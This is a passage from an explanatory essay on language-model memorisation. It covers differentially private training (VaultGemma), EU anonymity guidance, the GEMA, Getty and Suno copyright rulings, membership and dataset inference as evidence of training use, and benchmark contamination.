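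The protection is weaker for anything easy to guess. If a model trained without Anna's note would name her diagnosis 5 percent of the time, a model trained with it could do so up to 37 percent of the time without violating the guarantee. Differential privacy therefore protects better against recall of long, unusual passages than against confirmation of short facts.

### A language model trained with this guarantee

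In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter language model with differential privacy from the start, on the 13 trillion tokens that Google had assembled for Gemma 2. The privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in 9 billion.

The guarantee protects sequences of 1,024 tokens, not people or whole documents. By a standard result, if a text appears in k sequences, the guarantee for that text has ε = 2k. The training data could include the same document up to seven times, although most sources contributed each document fewer than three times. For a page that appears twice, the table's limit for ε = 4 applies. For a page that appears four times, the limit is the one for ε = 8, which is no real limit. The guarantee also gives little protection to someone whose details appear on hundreds of web pages.

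In practice, VaultGemma showed no sign of verbatim recall. Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples of its training text, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it generated the next 50. It never did, even when they allowed small differences, whereas every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison completed some. Judging by the number and size of its training batches, VaultGemma was trained on each sequence about four times on average, so lack of exposure alone does not explain the result.

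Private training greatly reduced VaultGemma's knowledge. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 11.2 percent, while Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 39.8 percent. Some of that gap may come from Gemma 3's newer training methods. GPT-2, an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, scored 6.0 percent. Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

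In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to facts in particular. They fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI and 231 about science that were too new to be in its original training data. The models then wrote articles from the titles, and an automatic checker compared each claim with the real article.

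| Training | Correct claims, AI articles | Correct claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

On the AI articles, the private model with ε = 8 did no better than a model that had not trained on them. The private models wrote false statements rather than leaving out what they had not learned. Human annotators found the same general pattern. Among the more accurate AI articles, they found support in the source for 54 percent of the ordinary model's claims and 32 percent of those from the private model with ε = 16.

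In a further experiment, a fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it. Under stricter privacy settings, the models did not learn facts even at the highest frequencies that Ramesh and colleagues tried. This is to be expected, since differential privacy is meant to hide any fact found in only one record. The guarantee applies equally to a patient's diagnosis and a harmless fact about a new chatbot. Accuracy begins to fall even at values of ε that guarantee almost no privacy, although the actual protection may be much stronger.

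### When does a model count as anonymous?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to anonymous data, so it matters a great deal to developers whether a model that trained on personal data is itself anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data-protection authorities, addressed this in December 2024. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the answer is that authorities must decide case by case, because such models are not always anonymous. Two things must be so unlikely as to be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used:

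- that someone could extract personal data about them directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

Authorities have to consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. A model the public can download may therefore need stricter testing than one only a company's own staff can access.

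The condition about queries concerns recall, while the one about extraction is wider. The EDPB says that membership inference may be possible in realistic cases and that developers should test for it. It also warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to that kind of attack, so a developer who shows that a chatbot never repeats personal data has not shown that the model is anonymous. The EDPB asks authorities to check whether developers used effective techniques such as differential privacy, and suggests that developers document the ratio of training data to parameters. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, that ratio largely determined how much of its training text a small model could retain.

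The EDPB issued more detailed guidance in July 2026 in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which was open for comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy (2026). Under the draft, data can safely count as anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record in it, link it to a record elsewhere, or draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from it. If any of these is possible, the data may still be anonymous, but the holder has to investigate further.

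An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests and depends on the data rather than on general knowledge. "Green is a popular colour" makes it more likely that Connor likes green, but the statement is not personal data about Connor. If the source of an inference is unclear, the EDPB suggests producing the data again without the person's record and checking whether the inference still works. Differential privacy, LiRA and counterfactual memorisation are all based on this comparison, but for a large language model it would require another training run.

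The draft also treats membership in a dataset as possible personal information in its own right. If someone can infer that Alex's details were in a dataset about a rowing club, they have learned that Alex belongs to the club. Knowing that someone is in a dataset can also reveal more sensitive information. In one of the EDPB's medical examples, a chart of diagnoses grouped by sex, year of birth and postcode reveals a person's diagnosis only to someone who already knows that the person's record was included.

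The EDPB counts an attack against anonymity if it identifies even one person with enough confidence. It describes an attempt to infer the salaries of all the employees in a large organisation that gets one salary right. This does not count, because nobody can tell which salary is correct. By this standard, only one of Carlini and colleagues' two imaginary membership tests would be a problem, the one that identifies a few people with certainty.

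### Does a model contain the works it can write?

Two courts gave apparently opposite answers to this question in November 2025, but the evidence before them was very different.

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the chatbot wrote them out largely word for word in response to simple queries. On 11 November the court upheld most of GEMA's claims, including its claim for damages, but dismissed a separate complaint that the chatbot had attributed altered lyrics to the wrong people.

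According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models and ruled that this memorisation is itself a reproduction under copyright law. The law firm CMS explains in *GEMA vs. OpenAI* that the court objected both to the storage of the lyrics in the model's parameters and to their appearance in its output. The output was therefore both an infringement and evidence of another infringement inside the model.

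This is a reasonable inference for long, distinctive lyrics, which nobody would expect a model to produce by chance. Popular lyrics appear on many websites, often with small differences, and the output does not show which copy the model learned from. That makes the inference riskier in a dispute about one particular document than it is here, because GEMA's claim was about the song, which all the copies share.

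In London, the picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Press Gazette* that Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. That left a claim of secondary infringement, in which Getty argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK, because making it there would have infringed copyright.

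The High Court rejected this in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, finding on the evidence that the model's weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's pictures (Adde, 2026). Justice Joanna Smith accepted that training on the pictures alters the weights but wrote that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

But Getty had not claimed that it did, as the law firm Burges Salmon points out. The judge did not have to weigh the kind of evidence that GEMA presented, so the ruling is a poor guide to how an English court would treat a model that writes out whole pages of a novel. The two courts do seem to differ on the law, since the Munich court accepted that something can be a copy if a user can get the work back out of it.

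That court made its reasoning more explicit in July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against Suno, an AI music company. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno has to pay damages. According to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026), the court found that Suno's model had memorised the six compositions in the case. The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store a work only approximately, and considered research showing that people can extract training data from models.

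Developers describe the same facts differently. In a footnote, Sinha and colleagues say that a model which memorises text is statistically able to generate it in certain cases, but deny that the model "contains" the text in the sense of holding a copy. Both descriptions fit the experiments, which measure what a model outputs and with what probability, so the dispute is about what the law should call a copy.

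The courts have not settled these questions. OpenAI's case is pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Getty received permission in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case was to go before the Court of Appeal in 2026. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich court mentioned a Hungarian case, C-250/25, before the EU's Court of Justice. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU court, probably in that same case, suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot reproduces news articles.

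All of these disputes about copies inside models depend on recall. It is unclear how the Munich reasoning would apply to the many passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that Llama 3.1 70B has memorised but would almost never output. If "reproducibly contained" means that a user can realistically obtain the text, those passages might not qualify. Recognition would still be useful evidence for the separate claim that the developer copied the book to train on it.

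### Proving that a developer used a text

An author who suspects that a company trained on her work usually cannot see the training data, so she may turn to a membership test. These tests provide weak evidence for most texts. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. The public collection used to train these models comes with unseen text from the same sources, which allows a fair comparison. No test reached an AUC of 0.6 on any source except computer code.

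Duan and colleagues attribute the near-chance results to the size of the training data, the small number of passes through it, and the overlap between seen and unseen texts. On average, 32.5 percent of the seven-word sequences in an unseen Wikipedia article also appeared in the training data. When they kept only unseen texts with little overlap, the AUC of the raw-loss test rose from 0.516 to 0.666 for Wikipedia and from 0.506 to 0.780 for medical papers. The models and their memories were the same, but the remaining unseen texts were less like the training data and therefore easier to tell apart from it.

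Differences in date have the same effect. Earlier researchers had tested their methods on Wikipedia articles from before and after a model's training, and one popular test reached an AUC of about 0.7. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) found that the AUC fell to about 0.5 when both sets of articles came from the same period. They then went back to comparing older and newer articles, but used older articles that the model had not trained on. The AUC was again 0.7, so the test had been detecting the articles' age rather than whether the model had trained on them.

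Maini and colleagues proposed testing a whole collection instead, which they call dataset inference. The author supplies samples of her published texts and of comparable texts nobody else has seen, such as drafts. A neutral party with access to the model's probabilities calculates several membership scores for every text. It uses half the texts to learn which scores are informative for this kind of writing, and the other half to test whether the published texts' scores differ on average from those of the unpublished ones.

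Averaging works because random variation between texts tends to cancel out, while a consistent effect of training does not. For n matched pairs of texts,

z = √n × (average difference in score / standard deviation of the differences)

If the average difference is a tenth of the standard deviation, a single pair is too little to detect it. With 1,000 pairs, z is 3.2, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. Maini and colleagues needed about 1,000 texts on Pythia models. Their method detected training on every source they tried, with p-values below 0.1, and always gave p-values above 0.5 when they compared two sets of unseen texts. Banaei and colleagues needed only about 13 pairs, but they had a twin of the model for comparison, which an author would not have.

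Averaging also magnifies any other consistent difference between the two samples. If drafts are slightly less polished than published texts, and this alone shifts the scores by a tenth of a standard deviation, 1,000 pairs will give the same z of 3.2 even if the model never saw either. Duan and colleagues' criticism is therefore at least as serious for collections as for single texts. A threshold of 0.1 would be lenient for an accusation in court, since even with perfectly matched samples, the test would flag one innocent developer in ten.

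The most reliable remedy is to choose at random which texts the model is trained on. Banaei and colleagues did this by flipping a coin for each pair of documents. A publisher could write two versions of each article and publish one at random, or add a randomly chosen code to its pages, like those in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. The codes it did not choose then serve as a fair comparison. Both methods must be planned before publication, so they cannot help with books that are already out.

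A claim about a single work can still be strong if the model has memorized the work as well as Llama 3.1 70B has memorized *The Da Vinci Code*. Most web pages leave no comparable trace, so a collection-level result may show that a developer used an author's archive, but not which of her articles it used.

### Can a model profit from test questions it cannot recite?

Contamination means that a test's questions or answers were in a model's training data. People often check for it by seeing whether the model can complete a question word for word. This checks recall, and we can't infer much from the result about the model's score on the test itself.

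A model could do better on a test question it saw in training without being able to recite it. Suppose the model gives the right option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.31, so it gets the question wrong. Four copies of a paper in the training data of OLMo 2 1B made each token of the paper about 8 percent more probable on average. If four copies of the test question did the same for the right option, its probability would rise to about 0.325 and the model would get the question right. Even with the same gain on every token of a 100-word question, the model would have practically no chance of reciting it.

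A trace this small helps only when the right answer was already almost the model's top choice. It would not be enough to make the model choose an option with a probability of 0.05. The effect of contamination on a score therefore depends both on how often the test questions appeared in the model's training data and on how many of them it would have nearly got right anyway.

Controlled experiments support the idea that training data can affect a model's answers even when the model can't recite it. Training on test facts like the invented ones that Davidson and colleagues taught their models would raise a model's multiple-choice score before it could state the facts. In *From Representation to Readout*, training on test problems could change a model's behaviour without making those problems easier to identify with membership tests. In that case, neither recall nor an ordinary membership test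 would be a reliable warning of contamination.

Conversely, Ovcharov's results for the Ukrainian exam suggest that clear evidence a model was trained on a test does not show that its score is inflated.

Some researchers look for contamination with a quiz. They show the model the original wording of a test question alongside several paraphrases and ask which one appeared in the test. This is a recognition test, so it can pick up traces that are too weak for recitation. It has the weaknesses of other multiple-choice tests, however. The original may stand out because a person wrote it and a model wrote the paraphrases, and some models prefer certain positions in a list whatever the options are. Running the same quiz on questions written after the model's training would show how often it picks the original without having seen it:

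evidence of contamination = (share of originals picked, suspect test) − (share of originals picked, new test)

A model that can't recognize a test's exact wording may still have trained on the test in another form. Duan and colleagues changed a few words in texts that a model had seen, and membership tests confidently classified the altered texts as unseen. Training on reworded test questions could therefore go undetected by a check for exact wording, while the model keeps whatever it learned about the answers.

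It is more direct to measure the gain itself. The makers of a test can write twice as many questions as they need, choose half at random to publish, and keep the rest private. The two halves are then equally difficult apart from luck, so

gain from contamination = (accuracy on published questions) − (accuracy on private questions)

This measures every benefit of exposure, whether or not the model can recognise or recite anything, but it takes many questions. With 500 questions in each half and accuracy around 60 percent, chance alone often produces a three-point difference, so a gain of less than about six points would be hard to establish. The private half also stays private only if nobody sends it to a company that might train on it.

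Contamination can occur alongside other faults, as it did in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. Its tasks come from real open-source projects, whose code and discussions are public, and automated tests decide whether a model's solution is right. OpenAI stopped relying on it in February 2026. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's stated reasons were that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the automated tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

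These faults make each other worse. If an automated test accepts only solutions that resemble the original programmers' fix, a model that works out a different correct solution fails. A model that retains something of the original fix has a better chance of passing, even if it can't write the fix out from memory. A higher score may then reflect exposure to the projects more than programming skill.
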